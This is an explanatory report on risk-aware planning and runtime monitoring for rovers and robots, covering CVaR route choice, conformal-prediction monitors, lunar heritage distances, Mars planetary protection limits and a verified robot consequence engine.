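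| Policy | Average | Worst 30% | Worst 20% | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try the shortest crossing first | 27.4 | 33.6 | 38.0 | 51.4 |
| Inspect similar ground near the start, then choose | 27.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 | 44.6 |
| Go straight to one other crossing, with the long route as a fallback | 28.0 | 32.8 | 36.3 | 40.6 |
| Take the long route | 38.75 | 38.75 | 38.75 | 38.75 |

The first policy is best on average, but its worst tenth of outcomes averages almost two weeks longer than the known route. The second policy makes a small detour in the wrong direction to look at ground that resembles the shortcut. This is a good choice because similar ground tends to be similarly difficult, so if the ground on the detour turns out to be easy, the shortcut probably is too. Lamarre and Kelly's program produced the detour without being instructed to gather information, because the detour reduced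 the average duration of the worst 30 percent of outcomes.

CVaR is harder to compute than the probability of getting trapped, because the best next move can depend on how many sols the rover has already lost. Lamarre and Kelly's algorithm finds the exact optimum by searching a tree of possible histories. The probabilities it uses are less exact, because Lamarre and Kelly assigned hypothetical rock densities to the shortcuts and averaged over 1,000 curves that might relate rock density to difficulty. The table therefore shows how the choice changes with caution, not how long Perseverance would have taken. It also measures lost time, which is usually less serious than losing the rover.

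### Recent planners and what their risk numbers mean

In *Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments*, Kelkar, Dokania and Nakka (2026) account for slip when planning each movement. A neural network predicts how far the rover's motion will depart from its commands. They compared these predictions with motion-capture measurements and calculated the range of errors at a 95 percent confidence level. The planner then simulates every candidate movement under many errors from that range and penalises the average of the worst results.

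In simulation, a planner without this penalty planned a path between two obstacles whose edges were poorly known. The path had a collision risk of 0.94, which a second stage of optimisation reduced to 0.29. With the penalty, the planner took a different route, and the final risk was 0.006. The steering effort was almost the same, 18.4 units compared with 18.6. Kelkar and colleagues also drove a small rover on granular ground, using motion capture to track its position. Despite slipping, it followed its planned paths with a typical error of 6 centimetres.

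The 0.006 is a score, not an estimate of how often collisions would occur. The formula assigns a risk of 0.135 to a point two standard deviations outside an obstacle's expected edge, but a normally distributed edge would extend that far with a probability of only 0.023. The formula also treats the points along the path as independent, so describing the same path with more points raises its score. The comparison between the two paths is still informative, but a mission could not use the score to check whether a path stays within a 2 percent cap.

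Other planners apply similar methods to slopes and uneven ground. *ProTrav* (2026) adds a multiple of the uncertainty in terrain height to the cost of crossing each place, using 1.645 for 95 percent confidence and 0.842 for 80 percent. In its simulations with a four-wheeled robot, changing the path-search method alone made navigation much more reliable, so a comparison of complete systems would overstate the benefit of its treatment of risk. *Occlusion-Aware, Quasi-Static, Stability-Oriented Trajectory Planning on Uneven Terrain* (2026) examines how uncertain ground would affect a specific placement of the chassis and its four wheels. Earlier planners such as STEP instead give each place on the map a CVaR cost that combines the risks of slipping, tipping over and colliding.

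### When the terrain model is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that the computed probability is only as accurate as the terrain model. The equations for the three steep cells are correct, but their result depends almost entirely on the 2 percent figure. Suppose that figure came from 100 tries, two of which trapped a rover. The true value could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 percent, and the risk on the slope anywhere from 0.8 to 21 percent. Nobody has even that much data for Mars, where Curiosity made 738 drives without getting permanently stuck. Confirming that a slope traps a rover at most 2 percent of the time would take about 150 attempts without a failure.

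Careful driving makes examples of high slip even scarcer. *Fleet-To-Lab* (2026), which estimates slip for simulated lunar rovers, has about 9,000 samples but few with high slip, because its data reflect a mission's preference for safe paths. Chiu and colleagues, who also had few examples of high slip, trained their network to rank patches of ground by slip. On new terrain, its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured one. When they left the rover's tilt, suspension and acceleration out of the training, the correlation fell to 0.32. A good ranking helps a rover choose between two paths, but a chance constraint also needs accurate probabilities. If the network predicts that slip will stay below 40 percent nine times out of ten, slip should exceed 40 percent about one time in ten, and Chiu and colleagues' tests do not measure whether it does.

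New ground can also look like familiar ground. Perseverance's planners misjudged the soil on the crater rim for this reason, and a model trained on the rover's earlier drives might well have done the same. Endo and colleagues tested such a case in simulation, using four pairs of soils. The two soils in each pair had the same colour but different slip. A drive across the map succeeded if the rover never lost all progress or slid out of control. The table compares the success rates with those on maps where colour identified the soil.

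| Slip prediction | Planner minimises | Soils look different | Soils look alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest soil only | Average | 71% | 11% |
| Likeliest soil only | CVaR, worst 1% | 75% | 2% |
| All soils, weighted | Average | 75% | 38% |
| All soils, weighted | CVaR, worst 1% | 96% | 95% |

CVaR did not make up for a wrong model. When the planners considered only the most likely soil, the CVaR planner did even worse than the one that used averages, because it was avoiding the worst outcomes of the wrong soil. Weighting all the soils solved the problem, but the program already had a slip model for every soil on the map. It could not account for a soil that nobody had described, and Endo and colleagues say they have no theoretical guarantee that the vehicle won't get stuck.

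Another reply is to give up exact probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) surveys methods that plan for a set of possible probabilities. For example, an engineer might be confident only that a steep cell traps the rover on 0.5 to 4 percent of tries, and a flat one on 0.05 to 0.2 percent. The slope's risk is then between 1.6 and 12.5 percent, and the detour's is between 0.5 and 2.0 percent. The detour meets the 2 percent cap even in the worst case, so the decision to take it holds even though neither risk is known precisely.

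Intervals can also show that a result is too uncertain to use. When Volk and colleagues allowed the probability of each face of the die in their board game to differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36, the best possible chance of winning ranged from 0.43 to 0.80. This change affected the chance of winning far more than the players' strategy did. A team that gets a range this wide for a drive should learn more about the ground before it refines the route.

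One way to learn more is to drive on bad ground deliberately, which is feasible on Earth. *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability* (2025) reports 14.7 kilometres of tests with two robots, weighing 75 and 470 kilograms, on surfaces that included mud, sand and ice. Its measurements show how unpredictably a robot responds to commands on each surface. Applying these results to Mars requires an assumption about how similar the soils are. A rover can also correct its slip predictions using measurements it takes as it drives, as in *Deep Probabilistic Traversability with Test-time Adaptation for Uncertainty-aware Planetary Rover Navigation* (2024).

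In *Scout-Rover cooperation*, Liu, Caporale and colleagues (2026) sent a walking robot ahead to test the soil. Its legs measure how strongly the ground resists each step, and a mechanical model uses this resistance to predict how much a particular rover will slip under a given load. They first tried the robot at NASA's Ames Research Center on artificial lunar soil that they had packed down, raked or sifted. The three surfaces were hard to tell apart by eye, but the robot measured average resistances of 1.80, 1.21 and 0.60 newtons per cubic centimetre. A more precise instrument gave 5.07, 1.34 and 0.51. The robot was accurate on the two softer surfaces but greatly underestimated the resistance of the firm one, which would make a rover too cautious there.

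The team then mapped a 10-by-15-metre area among the dunes of White Sands in New Mexico. A wheeled rover that drove straight from one target to the next reached the first but got stuck in sand before the second. It reached its targets on a route that avoided the soft areas on the map. An operator steered the rover along both routes. One drive on each isn't enough to determine whether the predicted risks were accurate, but the rover got stuck where the map showed increasing risk, which a model based only on the sand's appearance could easily have missed. The walking robot had to cross the soft ground itself to make the map, and it followed a fixed zigzag path that didn't account for its own risk of getting stuck.

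## Estimating the probability of a violation during operation

A drive that meets a 2 percent risk cap on the map can still violate a safety limit. Once the rover is moving, it collects evidence that the planners did not have. If its tilt climbs from 18 to 24 degrees within a minute, it may soon pass 30 degrees, but a threshold monitor like Curiosity's reacts only after it does. A predictive monitor forecasts the next few seconds of the drive and warns if the forecast comes too close to the limit.

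How close a vehicle can safely come to a limit depends on how wrong the predictions tend to be. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the errors of past predictions to correct a new one.

### Ranking past errors

The monitor needs a program that predicts the rest of a run from its beginning, usually a neural network trained on earlier runs. The monitor joins the recorded values to the predicted ones and calculates the robustness, or margin, of the whole run. If the tilt limit is 30 degrees and the predicted peak is 24 degrees, the margin is 6 degrees.

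To find out how far to trust that margin, engineers take *n* further runs that played no part in training the network:

1. For each run, they let the network predict the ending from the beginning, then subtract the actual robustness from the predicted robustness. A run with a predicted margin of 7 degrees and an actual margin of 4 gets a score of 3. A negative score means that the prediction was too pessimistic.
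2. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick the one with rank *(n + 1)(1 − α)*, rounded up. Here α is the share of errors they are willing to accept.
3. During operation, the monitor subtracts this score from each new predicted margin. If the result is positive, it reports the limit as safe at the level 1 − α.

With 99 runs and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the monitor uses the 90th smallest score. If that score is 4 degrees and the predicted tilt margin is 6 degrees, the corrected margin is 2 degrees and the monitor reports the limit as safe at the 90 percent level. If the predicted margin were 3 degrees, the corrected margin would be −1 degree and the monitor would raise an alarm.

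The method works because, if the new run comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the old scores. This guarantee doesn't depend on the network or on how the errors are distributed. It holds even for a poor network, although such a network produces large scores and many alarms.

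The rank also sets a minimum number of runs. With eight runs and α = 0.1, the rank is 9, but there are only eight scores. A 90 percent level needs at least nine runs, a 99 percent level 99, and a 99.9 percent level 999, which is more than the 738 drives Curiosity attempted in seven years.

### What the 90 percent means

The 90 percent is an average over calibration sets and new runs drawn in the same way, not the probability that a particular rover will stay within its limit on a particular drive. Suppose 90 percent of drives cross firm ground, where the corrected prediction holds 98 percent of the time, and 10 percent cross sand, where it holds only 18 percent of the time. The average is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 18 = 90 percent, so the guarantee is met, but it should not be relied on for drives across sand.

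A set of 99 calibration runs can also be unrepresentative by chance. If engineers calibrate once and keep the result, as they would in practice, the true figure for their set will usually be between 83 and 95 percent. With several thousand runs, this variation almost disappears.

The guarantee also bounds errors as a share of all runs, including those that trigger an alarm. If the monitor reports only one run in five as safe, half of those reports could be wrong without the errors exceeding 10 percent of all runs.

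### The first tests

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 recovering from a dive. The monitor predicted whether the aircraft would fall below 750 metres in the next two seconds. They used 1,520 runs to train the network, 5,680 to calibrate the correction and 100 to test it. The actual margin was at least as large as the corrected prediction in 96 of the 100 test runs, against a target of 95 percent. No aircraft that the monitor reported as safe went below the limit.

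They also simulated a car in a long left turn under two different steering programs, with 200 calibration runs for each. One rule capped the car's distance from the centre of the lane. The other allowed a larger deviation if the car corrected it within five seconds and then stayed close to the centre for five more. Across the four combinations of steering program and rule, the corrected prediction held in 92 to 98 of 100 test runs, about as expected for samples of this size. In three of the combinations, the monitor classified as safe one or two cars that then broke the rule. Lindemann and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate.

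A second version of their algorithm bounds the error at each future moment, then calculates the worst case. It can show which part of a rule is in danger, but it divides the permitted probability of error among all the moments. For the aircraft, that meant 0.05/200 = 0.00025 per moment, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The car had far too few calibration runs, so they did not try this version on it.

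### When conditions change

The symmetry disappears if the new run comes from different conditions. Suppose the prediction errors on firm ground follow a normal distribution around zero, and 90 percent of them are below 4 degrees. On loose ground, where the rover moves less predictably, the errors are twice as large. A correction of 4 degrees then covers only 74 percent of runs, but the monitor still reports 90 percent.

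Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, repaired the guarantee for changes of limited size. Engineers have to supply an upper bound, ε, on the difference between the old conditions and the new ones. One way to measure this difference is the total variation distance, the largest amount by which the probability of any event differs between the two. With this measure, the rank becomes

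*(n + 1)(1 − α + ε)*

With 99 runs, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the monitor uses the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. If the 95th score is 5 degrees, a predicted margin of 6 degrees passes, but a margin of 4.5 degrees, which would have passed with the 90th score, triggers an alarm. The minimum number of runs rises from 9 to 19, and to 99 at ε = 0.09.

At ε = 0.1 no finite correction is enough, however many runs the engineers have, because a change of that size could give one run in ten an arbitrarily large error. The required rank is then *n* + 1, one more than the number of scores. The doubled errors in the example amount to a total variation distance of about 0.32, far more than a 90 percent monitor can tolerate. If the engineers had known that the errors had only doubled, a correction of 8 degrees would have been enough. The robust method requires larger corrections because it protects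 against every change of a given size, including very unlikely ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested it on simulated F-16 altitude data with random noise that had a standard deviation of 3.5 feet, compared with 3 feet in the calibration runs. They aimed for 80 percent coverage and estimated the total variation distance at 0.142, which raises the rank from 1,601 to 1,885 with 2,000 calibration runs. When they applied the correction directly to the robustness, only the robust version reached 80 percent. In a second test, a simulated robot arm had to carry a box past a human inspector below a speed limit, and the box started one centimetre further along each axis than in the calibration runs. The versions that set a bound for each future moment covered more than 80 percent of runs, but their margins were wider.

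Choosing ε is harder outside a simulator. For the robot arm, Zhao and colleagues estimated it by comparing 800 runs from the old conditions with 800 from the new ones. Engineers with 800 runs from the new conditions could calibrate on those instead. The robust method is useful when they lack those runs, but then they have to choose ε by judgement, and Zhao and colleagues suggest treating it as a tuning parameter. Perseverance's planners thought the soil on Summerland Trail was familiar, so they would probably have set ε too low.

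### Several possible futures

A car approaching a crossroads may turn left, turn right or go straight on. If the right turn is illegal, the robustness is clearly negative for that turn and clearly positive for the other two options. A single interval covering all three runs from very negative to very positive, so it is of little use.

In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) calculate a separate interval for each kind of future. A diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, produces hundreds of possible continuations. A classifier sorts them into groups such as "left turn", and the program calibrates the interval for each group on past runs of the same kind. The 90 percent target then applies to left turns and right turns separately, so accurate predictions for a common manoeuvre can't make up for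 bad ones for a rare manoeuvre.

They tested this on synthetic data, with 600 starting states for calibration and 200 for testing. The table compares the width of a single interval with the total width of the separate ones, in units of robustness.

| Task | Single interval | Separate intervals | Coverage for each future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal that settles at one of three levels | 23.2 | 10.8 | 90–91% |
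| Crossroads, no right turn | 15.4 | 7.4 | 95–100% |
| Crossroads, distance from another car | 10.0 | 11.9 | 87–94% |
| Crossroads, both rules and a pedestrian | 15.0 | 8.5 | 93–97% |
| Robot among obstacles | 1.1 | Infinite | 86–90% |

Separate intervals were roughly half as wide as the single interval in three of the five tasks. They did not help in the task that monitored the distance from another car, where every future was safe. In the last task, the robot rarely took two of its four routes, and the program had too few examples to give a finite interval for every route. An infinite interval at least shows that the monitor has no useful information about a route, which cannot be seen from the single interval.

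Cairoli and colleagues write that coverage always met the target, although it was as low as 86 percent for one future. They measured the width of the intervals but not how often an alarm would have been false. The method does not predict which future will happen. That matters less for the vehicle's own manoeuvres, because the planner can compare their intervals and choose the safest manoeuvre.

### Limits that change, and limits checked from images

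Curiosity's planners change its limits between drives. A conformal correction for one limit does not apply to another, because the scores measure errors in the margin for that limit. When a limit changes, Lindemann and colleagues' network can stay the same, but the correction has to be recalculated from the calibration runs.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can be calibrated once for a whole family of limits. A neural network estimates a fixed list of 70 margins from a short series of images. These are the smallest and largest values of seven quantities, such as the clearance in front, over each of five lengths of time. An operator can combine the margins with "and" and "or" during operation. Under the usual rules of robustness, combining valid lower bounds in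 this way gives another valid lower bound. A limit on a quantity outside the list would need new training.

The monitor checks the recent past up to the present and does not predict the future. It still has to estimate distances and speeds, because its only input is images. These were small, computer-drawn overhead views made from position data, which are much cleaner than pictures from a camera on a vehicle.

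Hoxha and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated crossroads with pedestrians and on 567 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, each 8.8 seconds long. On the Waymo data, coverage was above the 90 percent target for every limit. The table shows the monitor's results for limits that had to hold over five consecutive readings, with the last column calculated from the other three. Hoxha and colleagues class conditions A, B and C as safety-critical.

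| Limit | Moments that were safe | Moments reported as safe | Unsafe moments reported as safe | Safe moments not reported as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 96% | 85% | 32% | 13% |
| Condition B | 62% | 33% | 7% | 52% |
| Condition C | 40% | 21% | 2% | 50% |
| A, B and C together | 34% | 3% | 0.2% | 93% |

For condition A, the monitor reported almost a third of the unsafe moments as safe. This is compatible with the guarantee because unsafe moments were rare, so these errors made up only 1.3 percent of all moments. For the three conditions together, the monitor made hardly any such errors, but it also did not report 93 percent of the safe moments as safe, and an operator who treated each of those as an alarm would soon switch it off.

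The guarantee for these figures covers one randomly chosen moment in each scene. A monitor that runs continuously needs a guarantee that covers all moments at once. Hoxha and colleagues also tested this by calibrating on the worst error in each scene. The monitor then reported no unsafe moments as safe, but the share of moments it reported as safe fell from 85 to 52 percent for condition A and from 33 to 4 percent for condition B.

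*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that lets engineers specify a condition with reference pictures, which helps when a limit is easier to show than to define. A rover team could, for example, supply pictures of rippled sand. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the monitor treats the condition as met when the numbers for the current camera image are close enough to those for a reference picture. Like Hoxha and colleagues' monitor, it evaluates what the camera has already recorded.

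Conformal prediction sets the threshold for "close enough". Engineers take the largest distance at which the condition was truly met in each calibration run, then rank these distances as before. In a simulated navigation task with 100 runs, this threshold let the monitor recognise 93 percent of true arrivals at a goal, up from 83 percent with a threshold chosen to balance missed and false detections. The share of false detections also rose, from 13 to 21 percent. On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor tracked the order of the steps correctly in four of five cases. In the fifth, the steps looked too similar to tell apart.

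### Predicting only what is certain

*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) does not use probabilities. Its monitor checks every continuation that a model of a rover's correct behaviour allows, and raises an alarm only if all of them break the rule.

In a simulated example, a rover measures radiation at waypoints in a nuclear store. After a high reading, it must return to the entrance and abort its mission. The model then allows no sequence of events that would complete the mission, and the monitor reports this two events before the rover announces that it is aborting. If the rover does something the model forbids, the monitor rejects the run because its predictions no longer apply.

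A monitor like this gives no false alarms as long as its model is right. But it can't warn that a wheel is about to sink, because soft ground leaves several outcomes possible and the model does not include soil. It is also slow for large models. Checking an event took about 2 milliseconds for the rover but 0.7 seconds for a densely connected test model with 200 states.

### How many alarms are real

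Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose 1 percent of drives would break a limit, and a monitor catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. Over 10,000 drives, the result would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would break the limit | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Would keep the limit | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

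Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or 8 percent, are real. Catching every violation would raise that share to just 9 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 percent would raise it to 48 percent, so most of the improvement has to come from reducing false alarms. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it lowers the risk of a violation from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

Whether 8 percent is good enough depends on how the vehicle responds to an alarm. Over Curiosity's 738 drives, such a monitor would have raised about 80 alarms, 73 of them false. If every alarm ended a drive, the monitor would more than double the losses from the 63 movement faults in that period. If an alarm only made the rover take an extra 47-second slip measurement, the 73 false alarms would take up about an hour over seven years.

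Conformal prediction does not limit false alarms, and its guarantee can be nearly meaningless when violations are rare. If 99 percent of drives stay within the limit, a monitor that always reports "safe" is right 99 percent of the time, so a guarantee at the 90 percent level adds nothing. A useful level would have to be well above 99 percent, which requires hundreds or thousands of calibration runs.

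Engineers can instead calibrate on violations alone, much as Kapoor and colleagues calibrate only on moments when a condition was truly met. Nine recorded violations are enough to set a threshold that catches 90 percent of new ones on average, but a careful rover team may have recorded fewer than that.

### Rovers and drones in service

The two NASA rovers now driving on Mars, Curiosity and Perseverance, check measurements against thresholds. As the rovers' engineers describe it, the fault protection does not calculate the probability that a rover is about to break a limit. Perseverance's slip tables and growing no-go zones allow for uncertainty when it chooses a path, but the monitor that stops the rover does not use them. The system that saved the F-16 in 2016 acts on a predicted flight path rather than a probability.

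The answer for drones is less certain. NASA's experimental Safeguard calculates a distance, not a probability. Commercial manufacturers don't have to disclose how their onboard monitors work, so one of them may already use a violation probability. The predictive monitors by Lindemann, Zhao, Cairoli, Ferrando and their colleagues have run only in simulation or on synthetic data. The two image-based monitors have run on recordings of real vehicles and robots, but not during live operation.

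Conformal prediction would work better for delivery drones that fly the same routes thousands of times than for a Mars rover, which crosses new ground on almost every drive. The drones could supply enough calibration runs for a 99.9 percent level, and new flights would usually resemble earlier ones.

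## Ethical rules as checkable constraints

Most of the limits so far protect the vehicle or keep it from hitting somebody, but some duties have other aims. A lunar rover should not drive over the first human footprints on the Moon, a Mars rover should not carry live microbes to a place where they could grow, and a robot that sees a person about to be hurt should arguably help. Engineers also have to restate these duties as conditions that a program can check. They can mark places on a map to protect the footprints and contain the microbes. To check the duty to help, the robot has to compare the outcomes of its possible actions.

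### Footprints on the Moon

*NASA's Recommendations to Space-Faring Entities* (NASA, 2011) lists the distances visitors should keep from American equipment on the Moon. NASA published it after companies that hoped to land nearby asked for guidance.

| Activity | Distance to keep |
|---|---|
| Landing near an Apollo or other lander | 2 km, or three standard deviations of the landing error if that is more |
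| Landing near a spot where a spacecraft crashed | 0.5 km |
| Driving at the Apollo 11 site | 75 m from the lander |
| Driving at the Apollo 17 site | 225 m from the lander |
| Driving at the other four Apollo sites | 3 m from the lander, 1 m from other objects |

NASA wants visitors to stay outside the Apollo 11 and 17 sites, where the first and last crewed Moon landings took place. The 75-metre circle contains everywhere the Apollo 11 astronauts walked. At the other four sites, NASA would like rovers to inspect how the materials have aged, so the circles are small and leave the footprints outside them unprotected.

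The 2-kilometre distance comes from the way a landing engine blows soil about. The soil leaves in a flat sheet, 1 to 3 degrees above the ground, and there is no air to slow it down. When Apollo 12 landed 155 metres from Surveyor 3, an older robotic lander, it sandblasted it. The finest dust can reach 2 kilometres per second, while rocks of 1 to 10 centimetres reach at most about 50 metres per second. Lunar gravity is 1.62 metres per second squared, so a rock can fly no further than

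*v²/g = 50²/1.62 ≈ 1,540 metres*

The lunar horizon is about 1.8 kilometres away. When a spacecraft lands 2 kilometres from a site, the rocks it throws up fall short and most of the dust passes over the site, but some sand still hits it. NASA describes this distance as a compromise, because some particles land at every distance and a much larger zone would make visits impractical.

The same formula limits wheel speed. NASA recommends that a rover should not be able to throw soil more than halfway to an artifact. At a distance of *D* metres, this means *v²*/1.62 ≤ *D*/2, or

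*v ≤ 0.9 √D*

The wheels may turn at up to 4 metres per second at a distance of 20 metres, and up to 0.9 metres per second at 1 metre. Curiosity is slow enough to meet both limits easily.

A rover's software can check these rules like any other no-go zone. A circle is simpler to check than a polygon, since the rover only has to stay more than 75 metres plus its largest position error from one point. NASA also advises operators to aim beside an artifact instead of straight at it, so that a rover that misses its stop command drives past. A rover that enters one of the open sites should leave before lunar sunset and before its mission ends, because an abandoned battery could leak. This last rule has a deadline, so it is not an invariant, and a rover would break it by standing still inside the site.

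### Who has to obey

NASA's recommendations are not legal requirements in themselves, but the *One Small Step to Protect Human Heritage in Space Act* (2020) requires NASA to write them into its contracts, grants and partnerships for lunar activities. NASA's administrator can waive them for work of significant historical, scientific or engineering value, but has to give two congressional committees the reasons 30 days in advance. The Senate's original bill would have covered every company that needs an American licence for lunar activities, but according to *President Signs Law Protecting Lunar Heritage Sites*, the final law covers only NASA's partners.

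Other countries have even less obligation. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States still owns its equipment on the Moon, and states must consult each other before doing anything that could harmfully interfere with another state's activities. But the treaty also forbids territorial claims. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Protecting & Preserving Apollo Program Lunar Landing Sites & Artifacts* (2018) advised against negotiating a new treaty, partly because other states might see the protected zones as a disguised land claim.

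The Artemis Accords, an American-led agreement on conduct in space, include a principle on preserving historic sites. Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) counted 70 signatories in August 2026. But the Accords are not binding, and China and Russia have not signed them, as Universe Today's *The Moon's Going To Get Crowded* points out. The signatories also plan "safety zones" around new lunar bases and landers, but *Artemis Accords nations grapple with how to handle emergencies* reported that they had not yet agreed how large these should be.

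There is also no agreed rule for spacecraft that operators deliberately crash on the Moon at the end of a mission. *Moon Heritage* (David, 2026) reports that a SpaceX rocket stage hit the Moon in August and that a heritage committee has since met in Italy to discuss guidelines. NASA's distances already cover discarded braking stages, but only its partners have to follow them. A program can enforce the 75-metre limit to within its position error, but whether a rover has to carry that program depends on whether its owner is a NASA partner.

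### Microbes on Mars

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains the main rules against contaminating other worlds. If microbes from Earth spread on Mars, scientists might never be able to tell whether Mars had life of its own. COSPAR therefore pays particular attention to Special Regions, places where microbes from Earth could multiply. The current policy, which COSPAR (2026) approved in November 2025, contains two limits for this:

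*temperature ≥ −28 °C and water activity ≥ 0.5, at the same time*

Water activity measures how much of the water is available to living things, from 0 for none to 1 for pure water. Soil at 10 °C with a water activity of 0.1 is too dry, and brine at −35 °C is too cold. Rettberg, Anesio and colleagues (2016) explain in *Planetary Protection and Mars Special Regions* that spacecraft may enter a Special Region only after strict precautions.

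Both limits include a margin for what biologists don't yet know. In *COSPAR Work on Limits of Life and Performance/Probability-Based Assessment*, Doran and Olson-Francis trace the temperature limit from −20 °C in a 2006 study to −28 °C in 2015, ten degrees below the lowest temperature at which researchers had then seen microbes multiply. The water activity limit of 0.5 has a thinner margin, because the accepted record low is 0.585. A 2026 experiment with imitation Martian soil found DNA building up at a water activity as low as 0.34, which may mean that microbes were multiplying. If other laboratories confirm this, the limit is too high. The experimenters add that present-day Mars is never warm enough and wet enough at the same time.

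A program can evaluate the two inequalities instantly, but a rover can't measure the temperature and water several metres underground, or predict them over the 500-year period used in a 2015 review by the National Academies. The review classed recurring slope lineae, dark streaks that appear on some Martian slopes, as "Uncertain Regions". People therefore have to judge which areas might qualify and draw the no-go zones, and the monitor checks the rover's position against those boundaries.

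COSPAR's policy is voluntary. NASA's own version for robotic missions, *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2021), is mandatory for NASA employees. *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, January 2026) lists the NASA provisions as due to expire on 24 September 2026.

COSPAR's rules for Mars may soon change. The planet's protection period now lasts 50 years from each launch. In the early 1960s it was 20 years, and planners expected about 100 missions in that time. Only ten spacecraft have made a soft landing, and Doran and Olson-Francis ask whether the period needs revising. They also describe a proposal to limit the probability of contamination, which would give mission designers more freedom in how they meet the limit. The proposal is intended to accommodate astronauts, whose equipment can't be completely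 sealed. COSPAR's panel has not reached a consensus on any of this. A committee of the National Academies (2025) is studying a related idea, "human exploration zones".

### A robot that compares outcomes

A map cannot show where a robot will need to rescue somebody. Arkin and colleagues proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks a robot's plans before the robot acts on them and blocks any that break an ethical constraint. But a governor that only blocks plans would let a robot stand still while a person walked into a hole.

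In 2014 Winfield, Blum and Liu built a robot with a "consequence engine", which simulates every available action and compares the results. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describe how it works and verify a version of it. Each person and robot gets a score based on the simulated outcome: 0 if they are safe, 4 if they collide with something and 10 if they fall into a hole.

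Suppose a person is walking towards the hole and the robot has three options:

| Action | Person's score | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to its goal | 10 | 0 |
| Take a short cut across the hole | 10 | 10 |
| Block the person's way | 4 | 4 |

When all actions are equally safe for the person, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Here they are not, so it takes the action with the lowest score for the person, which is to block the way, although it normally has to avoid collisions. If the person were walking away from the hole, continuing would score 0 for both, and the robot would leave the person alone.

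In the experiments, other small robots stood in for people. The rescuer robot drove towards them so that their collision avoidance would turn them away from the hole. The rescuer never fell into the hole, and with one "human" it succeeded every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent. The result depended on which "human" moved first and whether the rescuer had time to reach both.

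### What the model checker proved

Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine in Java so that a model checker could examine the program itself. They replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot and two people start along one side. At each step, the robot can move to any square, and each person has a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole.

The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that nobody falls in, because in some situations the hole lies between the robot and a person. Dennis and colleagues then proved a narrower property for each person:

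*if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never believes that they have fallen into the hole*

They also passed the model to a probabilistic model checker. The first person never falls in, but the second falls in with a probability of 0.71875, or 23/32. The same property holds for both people because it applies only when the robot has a safe path, and in every run in which the second person falls, the robot never has a safe path to them while they are in danger. Those runs satisfy the property without a rescue, just as a rover that never slips satisfies a rule that it must stop when it slips.

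The robot often can't reach the second person because of its first move. Nobody is in visible danger at that point, so it heads for the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and from there the hole blocks its way to the second person. The results would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among squares equally near its goal. The engine simulates only one action at a time, so it can't detect that a harmless move will leave the robot with only bad options later.

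The 72 percent figure applies only to this grid and not to the real robots, because the simulated robot can cross the whole arena in one step and the simulated people move at random, whereas the small robots headed steadily for the hole.

Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine without an arena, by having it choose among four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: a fall or a collision, for the person or the robot. This gives 16 combinations per action, and the model checker covered all 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. It proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the person in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. It also proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the robot in the hole only if it predicts that every other action will do the same or harm the person.

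These proofs take the engine's priorities as given and show that it applies them correctly to its own predictions. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a person will stop at the edge, the person can fall in even though the engine chose exactly as proved.

### Ranking rules that conflict

The verified engine settles conflicts by ranking people above robots. It keeps only the actions that are best for people, then chooses among those the best for the robot. Winfield's original program instead added up weighted scores for danger and for progress towards the goal, which works only if the weights are well chosen. In the example above, blocking the way scores 4 + 4 = 8 in total and continuing scores 10. If a collision scored 6, blocking would score 12, and a robot that minimised the total would let the person fall. A robot that ranks people first would still block the way, because the person's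 danger score would be 6 instead of 10.

The exact scores matter again when an action affects several people, because the engine adds their scores. Colliding with two people scores 8, which is better than letting one fall. Colliding with three scores 12, so the robot would let one person fall instead. Strict ranking can also rule out reasonable exceptions. Dennis and colleagues note that it might be acceptable for a robot to come too close to a person to save itself from destruction, but their ranking can't express this.

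A ranking is most useful when every option breaks some rule. In earlier work on autonomous vehicles, Dennis, Fisher and two other colleagues proved that their program never carries out a plan it identifies as unethical when an ethical one is available. If no ethical plan is available, the program chooses the least unethical one.

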